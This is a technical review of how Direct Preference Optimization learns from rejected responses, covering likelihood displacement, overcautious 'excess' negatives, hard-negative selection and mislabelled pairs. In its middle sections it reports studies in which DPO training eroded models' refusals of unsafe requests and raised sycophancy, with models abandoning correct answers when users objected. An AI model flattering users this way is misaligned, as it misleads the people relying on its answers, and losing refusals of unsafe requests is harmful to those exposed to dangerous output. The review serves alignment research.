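An update on a single pair can only raise the log-ratio, but it lowers the chosen response's probability if $g_c\cdot g_r$ exceeds $\|g_c\|^2$. This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient to be longer.

Excess negatives fit this description fairly well. If the level 2 answer's gradient had the same direction as the level 1 answer's but twice the length, the step would lower the log-probability of the level 1 answer by $s\|g_c\|^2$ and that of the level 2 answer by twice as much. The margin would grow while both answers became less likely. Real gradients don't align this exactly, but a rejected response that does the same thing as the chosen one, only more often, should tend to have a similar effect.

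The logarithm makes the imbalance worse as training goes on. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the logarithm's curvature amplifies the effect of the rejected response, which can come to dominate the optimisation. Doubling a chosen response's probability from 0.4 to 0.8 improves $\Delta_\theta$ by 0.69, and so does halving a rejected response's probability from 0.1 to 0.05, although the second change in probability is an eighth the size of the first.

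### The refusal experiment

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and studied which responses gain the probability that the chosen response loses. They call the displacement benign when those responses are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

Their simplest experiments trained a model on one prompt with one-word answers. The prompt gave a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. Averaged over ten runs, training OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to a low of 0.01. The opposite answer, "Yes", was among the words that gained most. The effect was smaller in Gemma-2B, where "No" fell from 0.65 to 0.44. "Never" is a more emphatic "No", so this is the nearest thing in the paper to an excess negative.

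Razin and colleagues explain this through the vectors that a language model uses to represent words. When "No" is preferred to "Never", the update moves the model along the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". If both vectors contain a large component for negation, most of that component cancels, and the remaining direction may align better with "Yes" than with "No".

For longer responses, they derived a measure that a developer can compute before training, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Let $H_c$ be the sum of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen response, and $H_r$ the same sum for the rejected one:

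$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r\rangle - \|H_c\|^2$$

This has the same form as the condition for a single step, with internal vectors in place of gradients. To test it, the researchers sorted a public preference dataset by CHES and trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. Models trained on subsets with higher scores consistently assigned less probability to the chosen responses after training, while those trained on subsets with low scores assigned more. Two simpler measures, the number of edits between the responses and the similarity of their final internal vectors, predicted almost none of this change. In pairs with high CHES scores, the rejected response was often the longer one. Overdone answers are often longer too, although the researchers did not study them specifically.

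In the most cited result, Razin and colleagues used DPO solely to train models to refuse unsafe requests, though the models already refused most of them. They sampled two responses to each request and marked refusals as preferred to compliance. If both responses refused or both complied, a reward model picked the better one. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal to another. DPO reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

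Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall and raised the refusal rate, and keeping up to 15% gave similar results. Adding a fine-tuning term on the chosen responses to the DPO loss also prevented the fall, but raised refusals less. The rejected refusals were near-misses, and the researchers did not select them for being too stern or too long. The experiment is therefore direct evidence that training on pairs in which both responses show the same behaviour can make a model drop that behaviour, but only indirect evidence about pairs in which the rejected response takes the behaviour too far.

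### What later work confirmed and qualified

Later papers mostly accept that displacement happens but disagree about its cause and importance. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reviews the proposed explanations and says only that pairs of similar responses "might contribute more than others". It also notes that several groups found that DPO harms performance on mathematics and reasoning. These tasks have few correct answers, so the probability lost by one correct answer rarely moves to another. A question about ibuprofen has many acceptable answers that include a caution, so displacement is more likely to be benign, unless training has made cautions less likely in general.

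*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) instead attributes displacement to the lack of normalisation in DPO's implicit score, which prevents DPO from fully accounting for responses outside the dataset. This explanation is consistent with DPO's derivation, in which the term that sums over all possible responses cancels out.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) examines DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model. This penalty, the KL divergence, belongs to a family of measures, each defined by a function $f(t)$, where $t$ is the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. The paper proves that a method can resist displacement only if $f$ has its lowest point at $t = 1$ or above. DPO does not meet this condition, because the KL divergence uses $f(t) = t\log t$, whose lowest point is at about $t = 0.37$. A new loss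 that meets it reduced displacement in the paper's experiments, which mostly used one model and one dataset. The condition is necessary but perhaps not sufficient, and it describes the best possible solution, not the path that training takes. This explanation may be compatible with Razin and colleagues' account, since a loss can permit displacement in general while similar pairs cause most of it.

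The pattern over time looks much the same in models that handle images as well as text. *ACPO* (2026) reports that under DPO the chosen response's implicit score rose briefly and then declined to about +2, while the rejected response's score fell to about −25. If these scores follow the usual definition, the chosen response was still more probable at the end of training than at the start. Razin and colleagues define displacement by comparing those two points, so this run would not count as displacement, even though its chosen responses lost probability for most of it.

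A fall in the chosen response's probability can also be harmless. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-Optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO and two related methods. Making the chosen responses more probable did not reliably improve a model's own answers. A curve fitted the relation between the two with about 25% less error than a straight line. High probabilities went with better recall of facts, while slightly lower ones gave more varied answers that did better on new prompts. Shi and colleagues suggest watching instead for two warning signs, a fall in the entropy of the model's ten most likely next tokens (a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over them) and a fall in those tokens' total probability.

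The advice to discard similar pairs also needs qualifying. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided a preference dataset into three groups by the gap between the two responses' ratings, and trained a model with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Results got worse as the gap narrowed, but the hard pairs became useful when they ran DPO on the easy pairs and then ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses from the hard ones. A small gap in ratings is not the same as a high CHES score, and some of these pairs may have had the wrong label. The remedy makes sense either way, because fine-tuning on the chosen response never lowers the probability of a rejected response that resembles it. Other remedies keep the pairs and change the loss. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) lists several, including DPO-Positive, which prevents the chosen response's probability from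 falling. It also proposes its own, which adds a gate inside the margin.

### What pushing the rejected response down does

An update that only lowers the probability of a response doesn't specify which responses should become more likely instead. According to earlier work discussed in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a single such update moves probability towards the alternatives that the model already favours. If so, when a model habitually gives too many cautions, making one overcautious answer less likely would at first make other overcautious answers, worded differently, more likely.

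Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether this account holds over a whole DPO run, where the model learns from chosen and rejected responses together. They generated responses from the fully trained model and treated them as endpoints. At each saved stage of training, they then computed

$$\delta = \nabla L_{\text{end}}\cdot\nabla L$$

where $L_{\text{end}}$ is the model's loss on the endpoint responses and $L$ is the part of the DPO objective under study. A positive $\delta$ means that an update on that part would move the model towards where it eventually ended up. Because gradients add, the researchers could score the raising of chosen responses and the lowering of rejected ones separately.

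On held-out prompts of the same kind as the training data, most of the effect came from raising the probability of the chosen responses, and lowering the probability of the rejected ones had no clear role. On prompts from a different dataset, the chosen responses at first moved the model towards its endpoints while the rejected ones moved it away, but this reversed later in training. A second model family showed a similar late shift.

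An endpoint is what the model ended up producing, so a positive score doesn't mean improvement. None of the rejected responses was included because it overdid something. If the pattern carries over to negatives that do, their effect would appear late in training and mainly on unfamiliar prompts, so a developer who checks only the training loss would miss it.

### When the starting model favours the excess

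Developers usually train against excess because their model tends to produce it. The reference model may then give the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one, which makes $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ negative. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls the reference "pessimistic" about such pairs and shows that the weight DPO gives them shrinks too early.

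The table shows a pair with $\Delta_{\text{ref}} = -20$ at successive points in training, with $\beta = 0.1$. Under the reference model, the rejected answer is almost 500 million times as probable as the chosen one, but for two answers of 200 tokens this requires an average gap of only 0.1 per token in log-probability. The last column applies a correction that Yuan and colleagues propose.

| $\Delta_\theta$ | More probable answer | Margin $m$ | DPO weight | Corrected weight |
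|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 (start) | Rejected | 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| −10 | Rejected | 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 0 | Neither | 2 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| +10 | Chosen | 3 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

By the time the model gives the two answers equal probability, DPO's weight on the pair has dropped to 0.12. This happens because the margin measures improvement over the reference model, so a large improvement from a very bad start counts as success. Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction.

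Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) had found its practical effect earlier, in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. They prove that DPO ranks a pair correctly only once the loss on it is no higher than $-\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta_{\text{ref}})$. For the pair in the table this threshold is 0.13, so the loss must fall by more than four-fifths from its starting value of 0.69 before the ranking changes. When they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on human preference data, the model at its lowest validation loss correctly ranked fewer than 10% of the pairs it had initially ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mainly because the model's margin had grown on pairs it already ranked correctly.

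Noisy labels set a further limit. Chen and colleagues show that if a share $\alpha$ of labellers prefer the chosen response, the ideal DPO model multiplies the reference model's odds by

$$\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\alpha = 0.88$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is about $e^{20}$. It roughly cancels a reference log-ratio of −20, so even perfect training would leave the right answer and the overdone one about equally probable.

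A model that ranks the rejected response above the chosen one may still write something else entirely. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and the quality of a model's own answers rose together early in training and then moved in opposite directions. Length also affects the ranking, since 60 extra tokens with an average probability of around 0.6 would lower a response's log-probability by about 31. A model that nearly always adds too many cautions may therefore still give any particular long answer a lower probability than a particular short one. A wrong ranking is most likely when the excess changes the wording without adding length, as with an overly warm tone.

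The correction by Yuan and colleagues replaces the reference log-ratio with zero whenever it is negative:

$$m' = \beta\big(\Delta_\theta - \max\{0, \Delta_{\text{ref}}\}\big)$$

Pairs where the reference model already favours the chosen response are unaffected. For the other pairs, the weight stays above 0.5 until the ranking is correct.

The main reported result is an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on two instruction-following benchmarks, but this version also used a better reference model and required an extra margin on every pair. With the correction alone and all other settings equal, the model won 55.9% of direct comparisons with the DPO model. The share of evaluation pairs ranked correctly rose from 55.9% to 60.4%. In an ablation on Llama-3 models, the correction alone gave a little over half of the total gain.

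The correction is still useful with a better reference model, since about 45% of the training pairs remained pessimistic even under a reference that had already undergone preference training. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the correction assumes reliable labels. When the reference is right and the label is wrong, the correction strengthens the error.

The correction may have another drawback with excess negatives, though nobody seems to have tested this. It is meant to help the model unlearn its habit, but it would also increase the pressure towards too little of the behaviour. The corrected weight starts at 0.88 on the pair in the table and at 0.5 on a pair the reference model already ranks correctly. If 20% of the pairs were excess pairs like the one in the table, and the reference model ranked all the ordinary pairs correctly, the excess pairs would supply about 31% of the total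 weight at the first step.

### Learning from the difference

The clearest evidence about what DPO learns from a preference pair comes from a study of sycophancy, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026). The study measured how often a model that had answered a factual question correctly switched to a wrong answer when the user objected, using 1,000 questions and 11 forms of objection, such as "Are you sure?"

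In the open model OLMo-3-7B, the sycophancy rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. The preference data had no examples of the behaviour. Only 4% of it was multi-turn conversations, and the chosen responses agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones (5.93% against 6.41%). But about half of the pairs combined a chosen response from a large model, Qwen3-32B, with a rejected response from a small one, Qwen3-0.6B. In the same test, the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Training on these pairs alone gave a rate of 35%. When the labels were reversed, so that the small model's responses were the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

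Blank and colleagues then trained 15 models on pairs from different combinations of writers. The best predictor of the trained model's sycophancy was

$$\ln\frac{s_C}{s_R}$$

where $s_C$ is the rate of the model that wrote the chosen responses and $s_R$ that of the model that wrote the rejected ones. It explained 76% of the variation. Writers with rates of 4% and 2% have the same log-ratio as writers with rates of 50% and 25%, so the fit depends on their relative rates and not on how sycophantic either one is.

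Six other contrastive losses, which train on preferred and dispreferred responses together, all made the model at least as sycophantic as the original DPO training had. Two of them, ORPO and SimPO, use no reference model, so the reference model cannot be the cause. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone produced less than half of DPO's increase in sycophancy.

Filtering did not remove the effect, even after Blank and colleagues discarded 60,000 pairs that a leading method had flagged. The signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset.

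The study covers one form of sycophancy in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Reversing the labels also trained the model towards the responses of a much weaker writer, so it changed more than sycophancy. None of the rejected responses was deliberately written to overdo a trait. The finding that the rejected response helps to set the level of a behaviour still carries over. It qualifies *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), which argues that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve and that the quality of the rejected ones often matters less. That may be true of quality in general, but the rejected responses can still determine how much of a particular trait the model learns.

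### Why an excess negative teaches "less"

If contrastive training teaches a model the difference between two answers, then pairing a chosen level 1 answer with a rejected level 2 answer teaches it to be less cautious. The chosen answer shows the right amount of caution, but the loss uses that answer only in comparison with the rejected one. This is an inference from the mechanism, and no experiment has yet isolated the effect for overdone responses.

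A small model makes it concrete. Suppose one number $v$ controls caution, and each answer's probability is proportional to its reference probability times $e^{va}$, where $a$ is its level of caution. The starting model has a habit of excess and gives levels 0, 1 and 2 probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%. DPO trains it only on excess pairs, with $\beta = 0.1$. The margin is $-0.1v$, so training drives $v$ down:

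| $v$ | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | DPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.50 |
| −0.9 | 31% | 38% | 31% | 0.48 |
| −2 | 66% | 27% | 7% | 0.45 |
| −5 | 98% | 2% | Under 0.1% | 0.38 |

The chosen answer gains probability at first because training lowers the average level of caution from 1.5 towards 1. The gain ends when the average reaches 1, at about $v = -0.9$. The weight is still 0.48 there, so training continues at almost full strength and moves probability to the answer with no caution. By the last row, the model almost never warns anyone, and the weight has fallen only to 0.38.

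A real language model can change in many more ways than this rigid one, and could learn to drop the needless cautions while keeping the necessary one. The rigid model also leaves out ordinary pairs, which would push $v$ back up. But it does show where training loses the information about the right amount of caution. If the same model were fine-tuned on the level 1 answer alone, the slope of that answer's log-probability with respect to $v$ would be 1 minus the average level of caution. Training would therefore lower $v$ to about −0.9, where the average is 1, and stop.

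## How hard negatives are chosen and whether they improve training

If DPO teaches a model the difference between two answers, much of what the model learns depends on which rejected answer is used. Researchers find or make hard negatives in several ways, and they disagree about whether the extra difficulty helps, partly because they use "hard" to mean different things.

Their experiments measure general quality or accuracy, such as how often a judge prefers the model's answers or how many maths problems the model solves. None measures how much caution, praise or detail the trained model's answers contain, so they give only indirect evidence about excess negatives. The most common test is AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares the trained model's answers to 805 questions with those of a fixed competitor. Its length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's tendency to prefer longer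 answers. Win rates are comparable only within one paper, because judges and starting models vary between papers.

### Editing a good answer

The most direct way to get a near-miss negative is to damage a good answer. A developer picks an important detail, has a language model change only that detail, and checks that the result is worse. In the level 1 ibuprofen answer, the edit might replace "stomach ulcers or kidney disease" with "hay fever". Srivastava and colleagues used rewrites of this kind for reward models.

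In DPO, creating a hard negative by editing a response risks likelihood displacement, but it also concentrates the training signal. The opening that the two responses share cancels out of the loss, so the update acts on the edited words and the text after them, whose context has changed.

Suppose a developer makes an excess negative by adding three needless cautions to the end of the level 1 answer. The two answers are identical until the chosen one stops, so the pair compares stopping there with continuing. Training on this pair may teach the model to write shorter answers as much as to give fewer cautions. The comparison would be cleaner if the developer spread the extra cautions through the text and cut something else to keep the length equal.

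### Collecting wrong solutions

When a program can check the answers, developers can get rejected responses without editing any text. They sample many solutions to a problem and reject those whose final answer doesn't match the known one. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, sampled 20 solutions per problem and paired a random correct one with a random incorrect one. Training a fine-tuned Mistral-7B with DPO on these pairs raised its accuracy from 76.8% to 79.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and from 23.3% to 25.0% on the harder MATH.

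They then tested whether harder failures work better, borrowing the idea from search engines, where a hard negative is a passage that looks relevant but isn't. They ordered rejected responses in four grades:

1. a random response to an unrelated prompt
2. a response to a related prompt
3. a wrong solution sampled at high temperature
4. a wrong solution sampled at a lower temperature

Temperature sets how random the sampling is. At low temperature a model mostly generates text to which it assigns high probability, so its errors there are ones it is prone to make. Jin and colleagues trained Mathstral-7B, a mathematics model, with repeated rounds of DPO on negatives at each grade of hardness, and its accuracy on GSM8K was higher with harder negatives.

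The two easiest grades don't answer the question at all, and a model can learn to reject them without doing any maths. For preference data, the informative comparison is between the two kinds of wrong solution. The benefit of hard negatives in preference data also has a limit. Jin and colleagues varied the temperature for a general model, Mistral-7B, and tested it on AlpacaEval 2. Lower temperatures helped at first, but much lower ones made the responses too alike and the results got worse. Their complete method improved on earlier ones by an average of 38.9% in relative terms on that benchmark, but it also changes the loss and reuses responses from previous rounds, so that figure can't be credited to hard negatives.

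### Drawing negatives by estimated reward

Hard Preference Sampling, the method of Zou and colleagues, needs a set of ranked responses to each prompt. The researchers took preference datasets with two responses per prompt, had a language model write 100 more, and scored them with a reward model. The method keeps the best response as the chosen one and draws a single rejected response from the rest. If response $i$ has score $s_i$, its probability of being drawn is

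$$q_i = \frac{e^{\gamma s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma s_j}}$$

where $\gamma$ controls how strongly the draw favours high-scoring, and therefore hard, responses. With three rejected answers scored 1, 2 and 3, the probabilities are:

| $\gamma$ | Score 1 (easy) | Score 2 | Score 3 (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | Under 0.01% |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| 5 | Under 0.01% | 0.7% | 99.3% |

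In the experiments, $\gamma$ rose from −5 to 5 during training. The model therefore trained on the easiest negatives first and the hardest near the end, so the results reflect the order of the examples as well as their difficulty.

On HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, the method raised the average margin of a Llama-3-8B model to 2.72, compared with 0.35 under ordinary DPO (both before multiplying by $\beta$). The answers scored about the same on automatic measures, with 0.430 from a separate reward model against 0.431 for DPO. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the margin was also almost the same, at −5.36 against −5.44 for DPO.

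Zou and colleagues interpret a larger margin as a lower risk of harmful output. That is doubtful because the loss optimises the margin, which can grow even while both responses become less probable. Direct comparisons of answers are better evidence. On HH-RLHF, a large language model preferred the method's answers in 58.7% of cases and DPO's in 13.6%, and the rest were ties. Twenty people rated answers to 30 questions, giving the method 3.93 out of 5 and DPO 3.82. The researchers sampled five responses per method and used the highest-scoring one, so the comparison may be less informative about typical answers.

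### Choosing a point in the reward distribution

Developers who sample many responses from the model under training usually take the highest-scoring one as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that with this method, increasing the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200 did not steadily improve results, and made them worse for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

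The researchers therefore treated the scores for each prompt as roughly normal, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and picked seven responses: the lowest, the highest, and those nearest to $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$. These give 21 kinds of pair, and the researchers trained each of four models with DPO on each kind, for 84 runs in all, using 200 samples per prompt. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 when the chosen response was the highest-scoring one.

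| Rejected response | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 16.8% | 43.1% | 15.9% | 33.5% |
| $\mu-2\sigma$ | 19.1% | 48.1% | 19.6% | 34.2% |
| $\mu-\sigma$ | 18.6% | 47.8% | 17.3% | 31.7% |
| $\mu$ | 17.8% | 47.7% | 17.3% | 28.9% |
| $\mu+\sigma$ | 17.6% | 38.1% | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| $\mu+2\sigma$ | 10.6% | 25.9% | 8.0% | 19.8% |

Rejecting a response almost as good as the chosen one gave the worst result in every column, and rejecting the response at $\mu-2\sigma$ gave the best. For the two Llama models, rejecting the response at the mean instead of at $\mu-2\sigma$ made little difference, given that sampling error on a single win rate is between one and two points with 805 questions. The same change lowered Mistral-7B-Instruct's win rate by more than five points.

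The rejected response that works best, at $\mu-2\sigma$, is still fairly easy to tell from the chosen one. If rewards are normally distributed, about 2.3% of responses fall below that point, so the rule skips only the worst four or five out of 200. This may help partly because the very worst responses are broken in uninformative ways, such as stopping mid-sentence. The training curves fit this explanation. Pairing the highest-reward response with the lowest gave the lowest training loss but not the best model, which Xiao and colleagues regard as a sign of overfitting. When the rejected response was at $\mu+2\sigma$, the loss barely fell.

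A simpler recipe for practical use takes the best of all the samples, however many there are, as the chosen response and the worst of only five as the rejected one. The lowest of five normal values averages about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, which is in or near the flat part of the table for the Llama models.

### Selecting existing pairs by implicit reward gap

Instead of making new negatives, a developer can search an existing dataset for hard pairs. The method of Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, works as follows:

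1. Take a model that has already had preference training, along with a copy from before that training.
2. For each pair, use the two models to compute the implicit scores of both responses, and subtract the rejected response's score from the chosen one's.
3. Sort the pairs by this gap and keep the tenth with the smallest gaps.
4. Train a different model on the pairs that remain.

Suppose the selecting model scores the level 1 ibuprofen answer 3.0, the level 0 answer 0.5 and the level 2 answer 3.2. The ordinary pair has a gap of 2.5 and would probably be dropped. The excess pair has a gap of −0.2 and would be among the first kept, because the method uses the signed gap rather than its absolute value.

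The researchers trained two models on the selected pairs. They tested a 2-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench and an 8-billion-parameter language model by its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Dataset (pairs) | Reward model: hardest 10% | Random 10% | All | DPO: hardest 10% | Random 10% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (385,000) | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
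| Skywork (77,000) | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback (61,000) | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow (100,000) | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

The hard subset did better than a random subset of the same size in all eight comparisons, which is the best evidence in favour of hard pairs. The evidence from comparing it with the full datasets is weaker. For reward models, the hard subset did better than the full dataset only on SHP. For DPO, it had a clear lead on Skywork and RLHFlow, but on Skywork even the random tenth beat the full dataset by about 1.5 points, so more than half of the Skywork lead came from training on less data.

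Training on the hard subset of Skywork helped most with RewardBench's deliberately tricky conversations, where accuracy was 77.9%, compared with 64.3% for the random subset and 68.9% for the full data. Accuracy on reasoning fell from 83.5% with the full data to 61.4% with the hard subset. The random subset scored 63.4%, so most of this loss came from having less data.

Qi and colleagues justify the method by noting that DPO gives more weight to pairs with small margins. But the margins in their calculation come from the selecting model, and the model that trains on the pairs starts by weighting them all equally. The argument works only if pairs that are hard for one model are also hard for another. This seems roughly true, since reward models trained on Skywork subsets chosen by three different models had accuracies between 74.9% and 75.9%.

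### When difficult pairs hurt

Pang and colleagues found the opposite for plain DPO, which did worse in their tests as the gap between the two responses' ratings narrowed. Small gaps are common. In UltraFeedback, where language models supplied the ratings, the two ratings differ by less than one point in about half of the pairs.

Their remedy, DPO on the easy pairs followed by fine-tuning on the hard ones, is called MixDPO. If $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the ratings of the chosen and rejected responses, the loss is

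$$L = \begin{cases} L_{\text{DPO}} & \text{if } s_c - s_r \ge \tau \\[4pt] -\dfrac{1}{T}\displaystyle\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_{c,t}\mid x,y_{c,<t}) & \text{if } s_c - s_r < \tau \end{cases}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the chosen response. Training goes through the pairs from the largest gap to the smallest. With $\tau = 0.5$, UltraFeedback has 7,387 hard pairs.

This raised Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.4% under plain DPO to 14.4%, and Mistral-7B's from 5.1% to 7.7%. But on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of demanding user requests, the Llama model's win rate fell from 20.4% to 16.6%.

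The gain also depends heavily on the threshold. Raising $\tau$ to 1 moved about a quarter of the data or more to the fine-tuning stage and cut the Llama model's length-controlled win rate to 6.5%, below plain DPO. At $\tau = 1.5$, the win rate was 3.8%, almost the same as before preference training. Another test swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next hardest, so that DPO trained on the hardest ones, and the win rate fell to 8.7%. This suggests that the hardest pairs hurt DPO's performance, at least in this dataset.

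The second stage never uses the rejected responses, so its results show that the chosen responses in difficult pairs are good examples to imitate, but they are not evidence that hard negatives are useful. This matters for training against excess, because a level 2 answer used as the rejected response in one of these pairs would have no effect.

Discarding difficult pairs did not reliably help. Pang and colleagues compared their method with SelectiveDPO, which leaves out difficult pairs by training only on those with a low validation loss. On Llama-3-8B, SelectiveDPO raised the ordinary win rate from plain DPO's 16.8% to 30.4%, but the length-controlled rate fell slightly, from 9.4% to 8.9%. Much of the apparent benefit may have come from longer answers. On Mistral-7B, the length-controlled rate fell from 5.1% to 3.9%.

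### What "hard" refers to

The studies use at least four meanings:

| Meaning | Usual measure | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Similar wording or meaning | Edits, embedding distance, CHES | Razin and colleagues saw refusals collapse, but Pang and colleagues got worse general results after removing similar pairs |
| Similar quality score | Ratings or reward-model scores | Near-equal pairs did worst for both Pang and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues |
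| Small implicit reward gap | Scores from a DPO-trained model | The hardest tenth beat a random tenth for Qi and colleagues |
| Uncertain label | Disagreement between people | None of these studies isolated it |

The first two meanings of "hard" pick out different pairs. Pang and colleagues measured both on UltraFeedback and found that pairs with close ratings tended to be further apart in meaning. They suspect a weakness in the embedding model, but the pattern is plausible because two good answers can take quite different approaches, while a small change can ruin an answer. When they chose hard pairs by embedding distance, their mixed method had a length-controlled win rate of 8.8%, compared with 14.4% when they used ratings. But the two runs also had different learning rates, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole difference.

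Similarity in a model's internal vectors seems to matter more for some tasks than for others. Razin and colleagues found that filtering pairs by CHES, a measure of this similarity, kept training from reducing refusals. When Pang and colleagues used CHES to keep half of the pairs in UltraFeedback, the length-controlled win rate fell from 9.4% to 6.2%. Keeping 90% gave 8.1%. The refusal data mostly paired one refusal with another, whereas a general dataset has many kinds of pair, so removing half of them also removes useful information.

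The maths experiments and the rating experiments seem to conflict because they use "hard negative" in different senses. A program can establish that a maths solution is wrong even if it shares almost every line with a correct one or is exactly what the model tends to write. When two chat responses differ by half a rating point, it is much less clear that either is worse. Hard negatives improved training in the maths experiments, where the labels were reliable. Pairs with near-equal scores made it worse in the rating experiments, where the same scores also supplied the labels. Other differences between the experiments, such as who wrote the responses, could also have contributed.

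SelectiveDPO still conflicts with the method of Qi and colleagues, because it discards the hard pairs that they keep. The DPO loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the implicit reward gap, so sorting pairs by loss is equivalent to sorting them by gap if the same model does the scoring. When Qi and colleagues compared the methods using a tenth of the data for each, the hard pairs beat SelectiveDPO's selection on all four datasets, for instance by 18.4% to 16.7% on UltraFeedback.

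The size of the subset may explain some of this. The easiest tenth of a dataset consists of pairs that a model ranks correctly with almost no training, while the easiest half also includes many moderately difficult pairs. Xiao and colleagues' results make this plausible, since both extremes did worse than the middle. Nobody seems to have tested both rules at several sizes with the same models.

### Mislabelled negatives

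A mislabelled negative is a rejected response that many people would prefer. Some come from careless rating and some from real disagreement. For example, a dataset's builder might reject an answer about ibuprofen because it adds a caution about asthma, but a reader with asthma would prefer that answer.

Such errors are more common when the two responses are close in quality. Suppose each rating is the response's true quality plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the true gap is 2 points, the ratings will be in the wrong order about 0.2% of the time. This rises to 8% for a gap of 1 point and 36% for a quarter of a point. A developer who selects negatives with scores close to the chosen response's will therefore also select more mislabelled pairs.

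A wrong label also has a disproportionate effect. If a model correctly favours the response labelled as rejected, so that the pair's margin is −2, DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.88. That is about seven times the weight (0.12) of a correctly labelled pair with a margin of +2, and the ratio grows as the model becomes more confident.

Selecting pairs by signed reward gap is especially vulnerable to label errors. Suppose the gaps of correctly labelled pairs are normally distributed around +2 with a standard deviation of 2, and those of mislabelled pairs around −2 with the same spread. If 2% of all labels are wrong, about 15% of the labels in the tenth of the data with the lowest gaps would be wrong. If 10% are wrong, that share would be about 60%. Qi and colleagues got good results, which suggests that their datasets had fewer wrong labels than this, or that the selecting model was usually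 wrong when it disagreed with a label.

In their results on SHP, keeping the hardest 10% of pairs gave a reward-model accuracy of 70.6%, but keeping only the hardest 5% gave 62.8%. The smaller subset still had about 19,000 pairs, more than twice as many as the Skywork subset that gave 75.9%, so a shortage of data probably doesn't fully explain the drop. Most of the pairs with the very smallest gaps may be mislabelled, although the two datasets also differ in other ways.

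Wrong labels do not always make a model worse. Pang and colleagues trained models on 2,000 pairs in which both responses had the same rating, so neither was rated better. Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate fell from 3.7% to below 3%, but Mistral-7B's rose from 2.4% to between 3.3% and 4.2%. Both win rates stayed below those that plain DPO reached on the full dataset.

For excess negatives, the risk is greatest when the excess is mild, because many readers might want one more caution than the developer considers ideal, while few would want one in every sentence. To detect this, a developer could ask several people to compare the two answers in each pair, then drop the pairs on which they split evenly or treat them as ties.

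### Where an overdone answer ends up

Three of these methods rely on a model's scores, so how they treat an overdone answer depends on whether that model already overrates the behaviour. Suppose it does, and scores the level 2 ibuprofen answer above the level 1 answer.

The level 2 answer would then be near the top of the distribution, so the rule of Xiao and colleagues would probably make it the chosen response, and training would reinforce the excess. Hard Preference Sampling would also reinforce it if the reward model picked the chosen response. If a person had picked the level 1 answer instead, the level 2 answer would have the highest score among the rejected responses. Hard Preference Sampling would then draw it more often than any other late in training, which is what a developer would need to correct the excess.

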